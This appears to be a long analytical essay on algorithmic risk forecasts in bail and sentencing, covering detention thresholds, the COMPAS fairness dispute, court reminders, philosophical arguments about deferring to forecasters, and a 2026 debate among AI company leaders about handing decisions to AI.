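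A tool's influence can also fade. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In a 2018 article on Kentucky, Megan Stevenson found that the state's 2011 reform changed bail decisions at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits. The release rate for defendants with low and moderate scores rose by only 4 percentage points, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the recommendations.

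Virginia's rules made the score easy to ignore. Judges had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but the score only added a lighter option to the sentences the guidelines already allowed. A judge could therefore refuse a recommended diversion without explaining why. Stevenson and Doleac argue that a risk score is unlikely to lead to reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from it. Such a penalty would make sense if the tool were accurate and the policy behind it sound. But judges may also return to old habits because they have noticed that the tool is weak.

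### Keeping the overrides that help

If Angelova's estimates are right, ending overrides in that city would have reduced misconduct without jailing more people. It would also have prevented the best judges from improving on the algorithm's decisions. Defendants' misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower under the better group of judges than under the algorithm, and 3.5 points higher under the worse group. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between the groups, because the researchers used the same results to sort the judges and to compare them.

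However, luck explained only part of the difference. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who seemed one point worse than the algorithm in the first half was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second. A court could therefore learn something from a judge's record, but most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for it to decide safely on that basis alone which judges may override. Choosing by seniority would be no better, since experience did not predict who did well.

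Courts might do better to limit the reasons for an override than to choose who can make one. In the city, neither group of judges gained anything by weighing the recorded facts differently from the algorithm. The better judges' advantage seems to have come from information that the score left out. A judge who overrides a score because of a long criminal record is probably counting that record twice, while one who learns that the defendant is about to enter drug treatment has new information. Judges would still need to find out whether such facts predict behaviour, because the less accurate judges also relied on facts outside the score.

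## How sure must a forecast be before it justifies detaining someone?

A judge who fully trusts a forecast still has to decide whether the risk justifies detention. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 15% chance of committing a violent crime before trial. Jailing them all would stop about 15 from committing one and needlessly jail the other 85. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad jail is compared with the crimes, which a forecast doesn't measure.

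### Two formulas for the threshold

Let p be the probability that a person will cause some harm if released. Let L be the liberty that detention takes from the person and H the harm that detention would prevent, both measured on the same scale.

One approach treats detention as a cost only when it is needless. Release then has an expected cost of pH. Detention has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, because there is a 1 − p chance that the person would have done no harm. Detention costs less when

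p > L ÷ (L + H)

The other approach counts the loss of liberty every time, even for people who would have committed the crime. Detention then costs L for certain, so it is worthwhile only when

p > L ÷ H

| Harm compared with detention | Threshold if only needless detention counts | Threshold if every detention counts |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | Never |
| Twice as bad | 33% | 50% |
| 5 times as bad | 17% | 20% |
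| 20 times as bad | 4.8% | 5% |

The choice of formula matters little when the harm is far worse than the detention, but it matters a great deal when the two are close in severity. If they are equally bad, a court using the first formula could detain almost two people to prevent one harm, and so do almost twice as much harm as it prevents.

The law professors Stevenson and Mayson argue in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* that American law requires the second approach. Courts may detain people before trial to prevent harm but not to punish them, so they can't discount a detainee's suffering as deserved. Stevenson and Mayson admit that many people feel otherwise, especially when a defendant has credibly threatened a particular victim. A court that gave the defendant's loss half weight would halve the second threshold, from 20% to 10% when the harm is five times as bad as the detention.

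Both formulas assume that detention prevents the harm completely and causes no other harm. But *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that pretrial jail can increase later offending and reduce employment. If the expected harm from later crimes caused by a detention were half of L, the 20% threshold would rise to 30%.

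### What a forecaster cannot decide

The forecaster supplies p, but even a very good record does not give it the authority to set L and H. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, and note that strict and lenient judges may disagree about which kind of error is worse.

This disagreement can be large. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that wrongly rating someone low risk is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly rating someone high risk. Under the first formula, those ratios give thresholds of 28% and about 6%. One judge could therefore release a defendant with a 15% risk while another detained the same person, and neither would have made a forecasting mistake. A more accurate forecast would settle their disagreement only if it moved the risk below about 6% or above 28%.

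A bare recommendation to detain hides this choice. If a tool recommends detention for anyone with a risk above 10%, its designers have in effect decided that the predicted harm is nine or ten times as bad as the detention, depending on the formula. A court that follows the recommendation accepts that value judgment along with the forecast.

The probability must also refer to the harm that detention is meant to prevent, over the period of detention. A 40% chance of any new arrest within two years doesn't measure the chance of a violent crime in the month that someone would spend in jail.

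### How bad is a month in jail?

Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure L and H on a common scale by asking people to compare jail with being a crime victim. According to UVA Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a podcast interview with Stevenson, respondents to the online survey first listed what would be hard about each experience. They then chose between options such as a month in jail and a burglary. Those who chose the month in jail chose again with a longer period, such as a year. Finally, respondents said how much jail time would be exactly as bad as the crime.

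The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. Respondents were asked to imagine both the jail time and the crime happening to themselves. Stevenson feared that if the questions had been about sending "George" to jail, people would have assumed that George had done something wrong and cared less about his suffering.

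By these figures, a month's detention is worthwhile only if it prevents, on average, 30 burglaries, ten robberies or one serious assault. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, an article by the same two scholars in The Appeal, suggests that a court might justifiably jail people for two weeks if each had a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time, because this would prevent an average of one assault per month of detention.

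No existing risk tool comes close to identifying such people. In a study of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, only 2.5% of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 people from that group for a month to prevent one such offence. If the offence was a serious assault, the detentions would do 40 times as much harm as they prevented.

The survey figures would have to be very wrong to reverse this conclusion. At a risk of 2.5%, a month's detention is worthwhile only if the assault is at least about as bad as 40 months in jail. Many crimes also don't lead to an arrest, but even if the true risk were four times as high, the assault would still have to be at least about as bad as ten months in jail.

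The most serious crimes are a bigger problem for the argument. The survey covered burglary, robbery and nonsexual assault, but not murder or rape. Someone who thought a killing was as bad as 50 years in jail would accept a month's detention to remove a 1-in-600 chance of a killing. A court would need a separate forecast for such crimes, because a general violence score does not show how much of the risk comes from them.

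Another reason for caution is that people may imagine jail or crime inaccurately, as acknowledged in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, which Stevenson and Mayson wrote with two scholars who had developed the same method independently. But nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been in jail. Their median answers, and those of people with experience of crime, were almost the same as everyone else's, which makes it less likely that the results come from ignorance of either experience. The survey also leaves out harm to families and neighbours.

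American jails hold nearly 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day. Some are held because a court thinks they may flee, a risk the survey does not address. For the rest, Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts give far less weight to defendants' welfare than to possible victims' welfare. On the survey's scale, detaining someone for a month over a 2.5% risk of a serious assault makes sense only if the defendant's loss counts for no more than a fortieth of its full value.

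### Eight wrong flags for every right one

Serious crimes are hard to forecast partly because few defendants commit them. Suppose 400 of 10,000 arrested people, or 4%, would commit a violent offence if released. A tool flags 60% of these 400 and 20% of everyone else.

| | Would commit a violent offence | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 1,920 | 2,160 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 7,680 | 7,840 |
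| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Flagged people have an 11% risk, more than five times the 2% risk of people without a flag. The tool's AUC is 0.70, within the usual range for pretrial tools. Yet it wrongly flags eight people for every one it rightly flags, because it flags 20% of the people who would not offend, and they outnumber those who would by 24 to 1.

Jailing everyone flagged is therefore worthwhile only if a violent offence is more than eight times as bad as the detention, or more than nine times as bad if every detention counts as a cost. If an offence is five times as bad, the court should release them all.

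The same tool's flags would be much more reliable in a group where violence was more common. If 20% of the 10,000 would commit a violent offence, the tool would correctly flag 1,200 people and wrongly flag 1,600, so a flagged person would have a 43% risk of offending. An institution therefore needs to know both the tool's error rates and how common the outcome is among the people it assesses.

### The COMPAS dispute

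Base rates also explain much of the best-known argument about fairness in risk scores. In 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' arrests over the next two years, treating medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
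| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have a medium or high score as white defendants who did not, while white reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disagreed. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, Equivant, objects that ProPublica's error rates ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending. The company considered the score equally accurate for both groups because a given score meant roughly the same risk regardless of race.

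Both sides used data that contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica included 998 reoffenders it had followed for less than two years but left out non-reoffenders with equally short records. Without those 998 people, the reoffending rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. The false positive rates (the share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score) stay at 45% and 23%, because the correction removes only reoffenders.

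The correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding intact, but it matters to anyone setting a threshold. It lowers the share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants.

### Why the error rates must differ

Suppose a score puts everyone's risk of reoffending at either 20% or 60%, and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 100 people each. Half of Group A will reoffend, as will 30% of Group B.

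| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% score | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| People with a 20% score | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Non-reoffenders with a 60% score | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders with a 20% score | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A score of 60% indicates the same risk of reoffending in both groups, but non-reoffenders in Group A are about four times as likely to receive that score as non-reoffenders in the other group. This is because Group A has more people at that level of risk, including more who will not reoffend.

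Chouldechova expresses the connection as a formula:

FPR = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and b is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag. If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but b differs, FPR must differ too. With a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups, ProPublica's original base rates of 51% and 39% would give false positive rates of 42% and 26%. Chouldechova also found a substantial imbalance when only high scores counted as a prediction of reoffending, which is the cut-off some critics thought ProPublica should have used.

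Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without relying on a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Let x be the average score of a group's non-reoffenders and y the average score of its reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, b, so yb + x(1 − b) = b. Rearranging this gives b ÷ (1 − b) = x ÷ (1 − y), unless y is 1. If both groups have the same x and y, they must have the same b. If y is 1, x must be 0, which means the score predicts perfectly.

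The result applies to any method of assigning risks, including a judge's private estimates. The conflict would therefore remain if a person replaced the tool, though it might be harder to see.

A court could equalise the false positive rates in the example by ignoring about three-quarters of the 60% scores in Group A. But it would then treat people with the same risk differently depending on their group, and it would miss 79% of Group A's reoffenders, compared with 50% of Group B's.

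The argument for using one threshold for everyone is that people with the same risk are treated the same way. But people who would not reoffend are then more likely to be detained if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. Chouldechova shows that if everyone who is flagged receives the same added penalty, the difference in average penalty between the two groups' non-reoffenders is that penalty times the difference in false positive rates. If a medium or high COMPAS score had meant 30 extra days in jail, Black non-reoffenders in Broward County would have served about six more days, on average, than white non-reoffenders.

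But the gap in error rates is not a reliable measure of unfair treatment. If police arrested 100 more people from Group A who posed no risk, and the score correctly rated them as low risk, the group's false positive rate would fall from 60% to 20%, even though nobody already in the group would be better off. The base rates may also be misleading, because they are calculated from arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol.

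### Reminders, supervision and release

The two threshold formulas compare jail with simple release, but courts can usually impose a milder measure instead of jail. If that measure barely restricts liberty and reduces the risk by a share e, jail can prevent only the remaining risk, so the second threshold rises to L ÷ ((1 − e)H). For a harm five times as bad as the detention, a measure that cuts the risk by 20% raises the threshold from 20% to 25%.

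Text message reminders can reduce missed court dates. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues randomly assigned 5,709 clients of a public defender's office in California to receive either no automated reminder or text messages seven days, three days and one day before each court date. Judges issued warrants for the arrest of 12.1% of clients without reminders for missing their first date, compared with 9.7% of those with reminders. The share jailed because of a missed date was 6.6% without reminders and 5.2% with them.

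The messages cost about 60 cents per person per case, so preventing one warrant at the first court date cost roughly $24. Preventing one warrant by jailing people instead would have meant detaining about eight of them. Because a text message costs so little and restricts nobody, a court can send one to everyone without forecasting who needs it.

Results from earlier trials of text reminders ranged from a 39% fall in missed court dates to a small rise in warrants that may have been due to chance. But Zottola, Crozier and colleagues (2023), in *Court date reminders reduce court nonappearance*, combined 12 studies of postcards, calls and texts, covering 79,255 people, and found that reminders significantly reduced the odds of missing court.

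Reminders can also make an existing risk score out of date. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that many pretrial tools were trained on cases without reminders, and so may overestimate the risk for people who receive them. If reminders cut the risk by a fifth, a defendant with a score of 22% would have an actual risk of about 18%, which could be below the threshold for detention.

A text message is unlikely to prevent an assault. Stronger measures, such as supervision, might, but they also restrict liberty. Suppose supervision takes away a fifth as much liberty as jail and halves the risk of a harm five times as bad as jail. If every loss of liberty counts, release is best below a risk of 8%, supervision between 8% and 32%, and jail only above 32%. If supervision were unavailable, the court would jail everyone above 20%.

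A restriction is worth imposing only if it works. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people with low risk scores charged with certain minor offences. Before the programme, judges often set unsecured bail, which defendants have to pay only if they miss court or commit a new offence. Albright found that unsecured bail did almost nothing to prevent either, but delayed people's release because a judge had to set it.

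The programme as a whole cut the time that eligible people spent in jail by more than 40%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Defendants spent 26 fewer days in jail for every extra missed court date. Leaving aside any effect on new arrests, keeping the old system would have made sense only if one missed date was considered about as bad as 26 days in jail.

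### When better accuracy changes nothing

A more accurate forecast improves a decision only if it moves someone across the threshold for detention. If that threshold is 20%, a court should release a defendant whether the forecast is 4% or 14%, even if one is much more accurate than the other.

The same can be true of a whole tool. In the example with 10,000 arrested people, suppose a violent offence is five times as bad as the detention and the court can choose only jail or release. Flagged people have an 11% risk, so the court should release everyone, just as it would without the tool. An improved tool might flag 70% of the people who would commit a violent offence and 15% of the others. Its AUC would rise from 0.70 to 0.775, a large improvement for this field, but flagged people would have only a 16% risk, so the court should still release everyone.

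A tool that flagged 80% of future offenders and 10% of the others would change the decisions, because the people it flagged would have a 25% risk of offending. A version of the original tool that identified a smaller group with a much higher risk could also change them, even if it ranked everyone else no better.

Adding a milder option than jail can make a weak forecast useful. An 11% risk is too low to justify jail but high enough to justify the supervision described above, so with that option even the original tool would affect 2,160 people. Improving the forecast, by contrast, may not be enough to justify jail. The current top group in COMPAS has a 2.5% monthly risk of a violent arrest. Even if a new version could identify a group with twice that risk, the survey's values would still not justify jailing its members for a month to prevent serious assaults.

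## Is an accurate forecast a good enough reason to restrict a person's liberty?

Suppose a well-tested forecaster puts a defendant's risk above the threshold at which detention prevents more harm than it causes. A court might still be wrong to detain the defendant, because it also owes people fair treatment and reasons they can challenge. But ignoring a forecaster that is more accurate than the judge also harms people, including defendants who go to jail because the judge overestimated their risk.

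### The argument for following the better forecaster

The best-known argument for obeying someone else's judgment comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argues in *The Problem of Authority* that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), his usual test is whether people would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by judging for themselves. A driver on an unfamiliar road may do better by obeying the speed limit than by guessing a safe speed. The limit then replaces the driver's own reasoning about speed, because weighing the two together would bring back the driver's errors.

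The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief in 2012. She argued that if an authority is more likely than I am to be right, I should adopt its belief and let that replace my own reasons. *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (Wright, 2016) describes her argument as an extension of Raz's.

In an invented example, a judge and a tool each predict whether 100 defendants will reoffend. They agree about 70 people and are right about 60 of those. Of the 30 they disagree about, the tool is right about 20 and the judge about 10, so the tool gets 80 right overall and the judge 70. If the judge follows her own view in half of the disagreements, without knowing when she is more likely to be right, she can expect to get 75 right, which is better than ignoring the tool but worse than always following it.

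Raz's theory allows people to override a directive when it is clearly wrong, as long as they do not reopen the question in every case. It also gives an authority power only over people who would do better by following it. In the city where Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm, the theory would support deference by most judges but not by the best ones.

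The judges would need to know which group they were in. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes Raz's later view that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". On this view, even an accurate score has no authority over a judge if nobody has tested it on local cases.

### From a prediction to a decision

Philosophers distinguish authority over belief from authority over action. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe she is ill, but does not oblige her to have an operation. A risk score likewise gives a judge a reason to believe something about a defendant. A judge who concludes that she should follow the tool's recommendation because it predicts better must also assume either that nothing except the prediction matters to the decision or that the tool has weighed everything else correctly.

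Raz holds that an authority must base its directives on the reasons that already apply to its subjects, and Kirby explains that this means trying to weigh those reasons. A judge's reasons include the defendant's loss of liberty and the limits of the law. A points table based on age and criminal record does not weigh these, so on Raz's theory it could replace the judge's estimate of risk but not her decision.

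An accurate forecast nearly settles the decision if the law has made risk the only question and fixed the threshold. It settles much less in sentencing, where what the offender deserves also matters. Suppose two people plan and commit a burglary together, and one has a 20% risk of reoffending and the other 60%. If they are equally to blame, a longer sentence for the second punishes him partly for something he has not done. A legislature could compromise by basing the range of sentences on blame and allowing judges to consider risk only within that range.

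Mercy can also outweigh a forecast. A prison may release a dying man to his family even though he is more likely to reoffend than someone it keeps inside. It releases him because he is dying, so a more accurate forecast would change the decision only if it showed that he posed a serious risk.

Rights can rule out detention no matter how high the predicted risk is or how accurate the forecast. A state has to release someone who has finished a prison sentence, even if a good forecaster puts the risk of another crime at 40%, unless a special scheme for preventive detention applies.

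Raz's argument is also hard to use to justify detention, because the score helps the judge but the defendant loses his liberty. Jailing someone who would never have offended does not help him act better on his own reasons. The state therefore needs a separate justification for detaining him for other people's benefit.

Stephen Darwall raises a similar objection to Raz. A client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, but the adviser has no right to demand obedience. Raz's defenders can reply that people are free not to pursue money, whereas everyone has a duty not to harm others. That reply helps explain why the state may restrain dangerous people, but not why the most accurate forecaster should decide who is dangerous.

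### Evidence about a group

Many people also object to judging a person by statistics about others. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the standard example in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of a ticket. It is 50.1% likely that he did not pay, and civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet most people think he should win. If the statistic were enough to decide the case against him, the organisers could sue every spectator and collect again from the 499 who had paid.

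The discomfort remains when the probability is higher. Even if only ten people had paid, it would seem wrong to find a particular spectator liable without evidence about what he did.

In 1986 Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the case lacks evidence with the right causal connection to the individual. If a witness reports seeing the man climb the fence, his climbing it probably caused the report. The headcount has no such connection to him, since it is equally strong evidence against everyone in the stands.

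David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a different account in 2012. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him climb the fence, but the statistical evidence against him would have been essentially the same. They argue that this difference matters to the law largely because of incentives. If courts relied on headcounts, buying a ticket would do almost nothing to protect a spectator from a lawsuit.

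Both accounts raise problems for risk scores. A future crime cannot cause today's evidence, so on Thomson's account the evidence would need some other causal link to the crime. A threat might qualify, because one plan can produce both the threat and a later attack. Being 20 years old has a much weaker link to a later crime. A score also fails the test that Enoch and his co-authors propose, because a defendant who was not going to offend would usually have the same record and score.

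The argument from incentives is a stronger objection to using some facts than others. People can avoid a worse score by coming to court, but they cannot change their age. An institution that accepts the argument should therefore prefer facts that people control, even though this may make its forecasts much less accurate. Age is one of the two facts that Dressel and Farid used to nearly match the accuracy of COMPAS, the commercial risk score.

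The usual reply to this objection is that experts generalise from groups too. A judge who detains a man because he seems evasive is relying on a belief about how evasive people behave, and has probably not checked that belief against data. The man might have seemed just as evasive if he had been planning to return to court. If group evidence cannot justify detention, most human predictions of danger cannot justify it either. The objection therefore counts against preventive detention in general, and gives a court no reason to prefer a judge's forecast to a formula's.

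The objection based on the rodeo case also has less force before trial than at sentencing. That case is about whether someone did something wrong, while pretrial detention, like quarantine, is not supposed to blame anyone. A longer sentence does express blame, so a court must justify it with evidence of what the person did. Even before trial, a hearing may turn up evidence about the individual, such as a threat or a plane ticket, and a high score is no reason to stop looking for it.

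### Reasons a person can challenge

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that when officials exercise power over people, we must care how they reached the decision and whether they had the authority to make it, as well as whether the outcome is correct. If officials rely on an opaque system, it is hard to find out how they reached the decision.

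Lazar accepts that people can sometimes tolerate opacity. In medicine, researchers can run trials to measure how accurate a machine's guidance is, and a patient who wants to recover may reasonably care about little besides that accuracy. But even a study showing that detaining people with high scores reduces crime can't establish that the court treated a particular defendant properly.

Critics answer that human decisions are opaque as well. Lazar rejects this as too depressing a view of people's capacity for rational decisions, but evidence from bail courts partly supports the critics. Judges in one older study said they considered many facts, but they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. The less accurate judges in Angelova's study released fewer people after police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime, though presumably none of them gave that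 arrest as a reason.

A judge's stated reason can be useful even if it was not why she made the decision. A defence lawyer can show that the reason is false, unlawful or inconsistent with an earlier decision, and a higher court can then reverse the order. A judge who lets a forecast replace her own reasoning gives them much less to examine. Lange makes a similar point about doctors who defer to an AI diagnosis without knowing which features of the case mattered most.

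Some machines do well by this standard. If a points table counts someone else's missed court date against a defendant, he can prove the mistake and a clerk can recalculate the score. He could not correct a judge's hunch this way. Fixed scores also treat like cases alike, which is one of the rule-of-law standards in Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024). When judges decide, a defendant's chance of release can depend heavily on which judge hears the case.

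COMPAS is much harder for a defendant to challenge than a simple table of weights, because its owner publishes little about how it works. A language model can give fluent reasons for its forecast, but they may not be what led to it, so a defendant could check its facts without learning what would have changed the result. Even with a simple table, one defendant at a bail hearing has little chance of getting the weights changed, so someone else has to examine them before the court adopts the tool.

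### The case against predictive optimization

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who doubted that AI would forecast geopolitical events much better than trained people, also criticize forecasts about individuals. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict a person's future so that an institution can make a decision about that person. A college that admits applicants according to their predicted grades is using predictive optimization, but one that admits everyone above a fixed test score is not.

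The team reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight with serious consequences. These included COMPAS and the child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County. The team identified seven recurring flaws.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting higher bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending can increase that risk |
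| The tool predicts something other than what matters | A health tool predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs |
| The training data do not match the place of use | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Events in people's lives are hard to predict | A hospital tool for predicting sepsis had an advertised AUC of at least 0.76, but scored 0.63 in a later study |
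| Technical changes cannot remove unequal performance between groups | COMPAS has different false positive rates for Black and white defendants |
| People cannot contest the result properly | Defendants cannot correct wrong criminal-history data used by COMPAS |
| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their own |

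Wang and colleagues report concrete evidence of six flaws in COMPAS and partial evidence of a seventh, that people could game its questionnaire. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, they found only partial evidence of each of the seven flaws. They attribute such gaps in the evidence to company secrecy and a lack of research.

A fictional example illustrates the flaws in using forecasts to restrict liberty. A state replaces its minimum driving age with a forecast of each applicant's accident risk. It expects to license 10% more teenagers and have 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers. But wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict accidents, so families move house to get a better score. Teenagers who pass take more risks because they think they are safe drivers, and those who fail cannot find out why.

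Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization systems are illegitimate by default. Developers and the institutions that use their systems would have to answer 27 questions about the flaws, so campaigners would not have to prove harm each time. The burden should be heaviest where a public body imposes severe consequences on people who cannot go elsewhere, as in pretrial detention. In the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues argue that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning that it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

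Much of the list applies to judges too. They also predict outcomes that are hard to predict, and removing the tool would not make two groups' rates of reoffending equal. A court might do no better without a tool, even if the tool falls short of its developer's claims. Wang's team partly agrees, allowing that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harms. One alternative it suggests, a lottery among qualified applicants, might suit college places, but the team doubts that it would suit bail.

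The most important flaw for courts is that predicting an outcome doesn't establish what to do about it. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that some policy problems need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang's team found no such problem among its cases. Bail comes closer than most, since people in jail can't commit crimes outside it. But detention can make them more likely to offend later, so a court needs evidence about that effect as well as a risk score.

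### Is a biased machine easier to fix than a biased judge?

Defenders of algorithms think these tools can remedy bias. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination much easier to detect if the law requires institutions to keep the right records. A judge may discriminate without knowing it, or hide it behind an acceptable reason. An algorithm's designers, however, have to choose which outcome to predict, which facts to use and which data to train it on, and investigators can examine each choice.

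Investigators can also run experiments on an algorithm that would be impossible with a judge. They can change only the defendant's race or address in a file and run the algorithm again, and they can do this for thousands of files before the tool affects anyone.

Finding bias in people takes more work. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 invented résumés, and those with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. The study revealed discrimination across many employers, but it could not show what any one manager was thinking or give managers a way to stop discriminating.

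An algorithm can also be easier to correct than human judgment. The health tool in the table underestimated the needs of Black patients. Ziad Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues found that this was because it predicted costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. They showed in 2019 that predicting something closer to health greatly reduced the bias. A revised tool applies the correction to every patient at once, whereas a hospital would have to persuade its doctors one by one.

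Better predictions could also help the people whom the current system treats worst. In the New York bail data, Kleinberg's team found that an algorithm could reduce crime or jailing while reducing racial disparities. Citing the same results, Sunstein argues that algorithms can correct ordinary errors of judgment, such as judges giving too much weight to the current charge.

This argument is strong for tools that outsiders can inspect but weak for those whose owners keep the method secret. An audit is also limited by the outcome data it uses, so a test against arrest records can miss bias in the arrests themselves. Someone must also act on the audit's findings.

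### Prediction as a form of power

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy* (2026), connects prediction with power. Harford quotes her as saying that the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow is to "make them be there".

Detention is an extreme case of a decision that prevents anyone from checking the forecast behind it. Suppose a court jails a man because a tool gives him a 70% chance of fleeing. He cannot flee from jail, so he has no way to prove the forecast wrong. If he loses his job while in jail and later commits a theft, his record may seem to confirm that he was a bad risk all along.

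A judge without a tool can also jail people on predictions that are just as hard to disprove, but a mistake in a national points table affects defendants in every county that uses it, not just those who come before one judge. A correction can spread just as widely, so it matters a great deal who can make one. Wang's team warns that agencies buying these tools often do not realise they are handing policy choices to the developer. A company that sets the line between "medium risk" and "high risk" can affect who goes to jail without being accountable to defendants or voters.

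Véliz's remark also suggests a reason to try helping people before confining them. A text message reminding a person of a court date may change what he does, but it leaves him free to prove the forecast wrong.

### Who authorises the decision?

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar asks what democratic authority AI companies think they have to build such disruptive technology. Courts face a smaller version of this question whenever they adopt a forecasting tool. If a company or a court office decided in private which outcome to predict and what risk threshold to use, the tool's accuracy does not make up for the lack of public approval.

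Voters have not approved each judge's private threshold either. A legislature could debate which harms justify detention and at what level of risk, then publish the answer. Forecasts would make such a rule easier to apply because they provide a probability to compare with the threshold. Democratic accountability is therefore a reason to object to secret or outsourced choices, but not to forecasts themselves.

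According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nathan Adams amends Raz's theory by arguing that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's duties. A points table cannot recognise that responsibility, so some person or office must still answer for the result.

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view make what is essentially the track-record argument for deference. They compare it to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

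Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said people should stay in charge in many other cases, even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

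Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its original report.

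These executives all have products to sell, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before. But Amodei, Altman and Alexandr Wang all say that people should keep control of society, so they disagree less about the principle than they appear to in the exchange.

Amodei's distinction is useful for courts, although detention involves both sides of it. A machine could estimate a defendant's risk alone, but jailing the defendant is an act of government, however little work it takes. The comparison with cars also fails here, because a passenger chooses to get in and wants to arrive safely, while a defendant has not agreed to the forecast and may gain nothing from it. If a judge signs every order that a machine recommends, the machine is in practice deciding who goes to jail.

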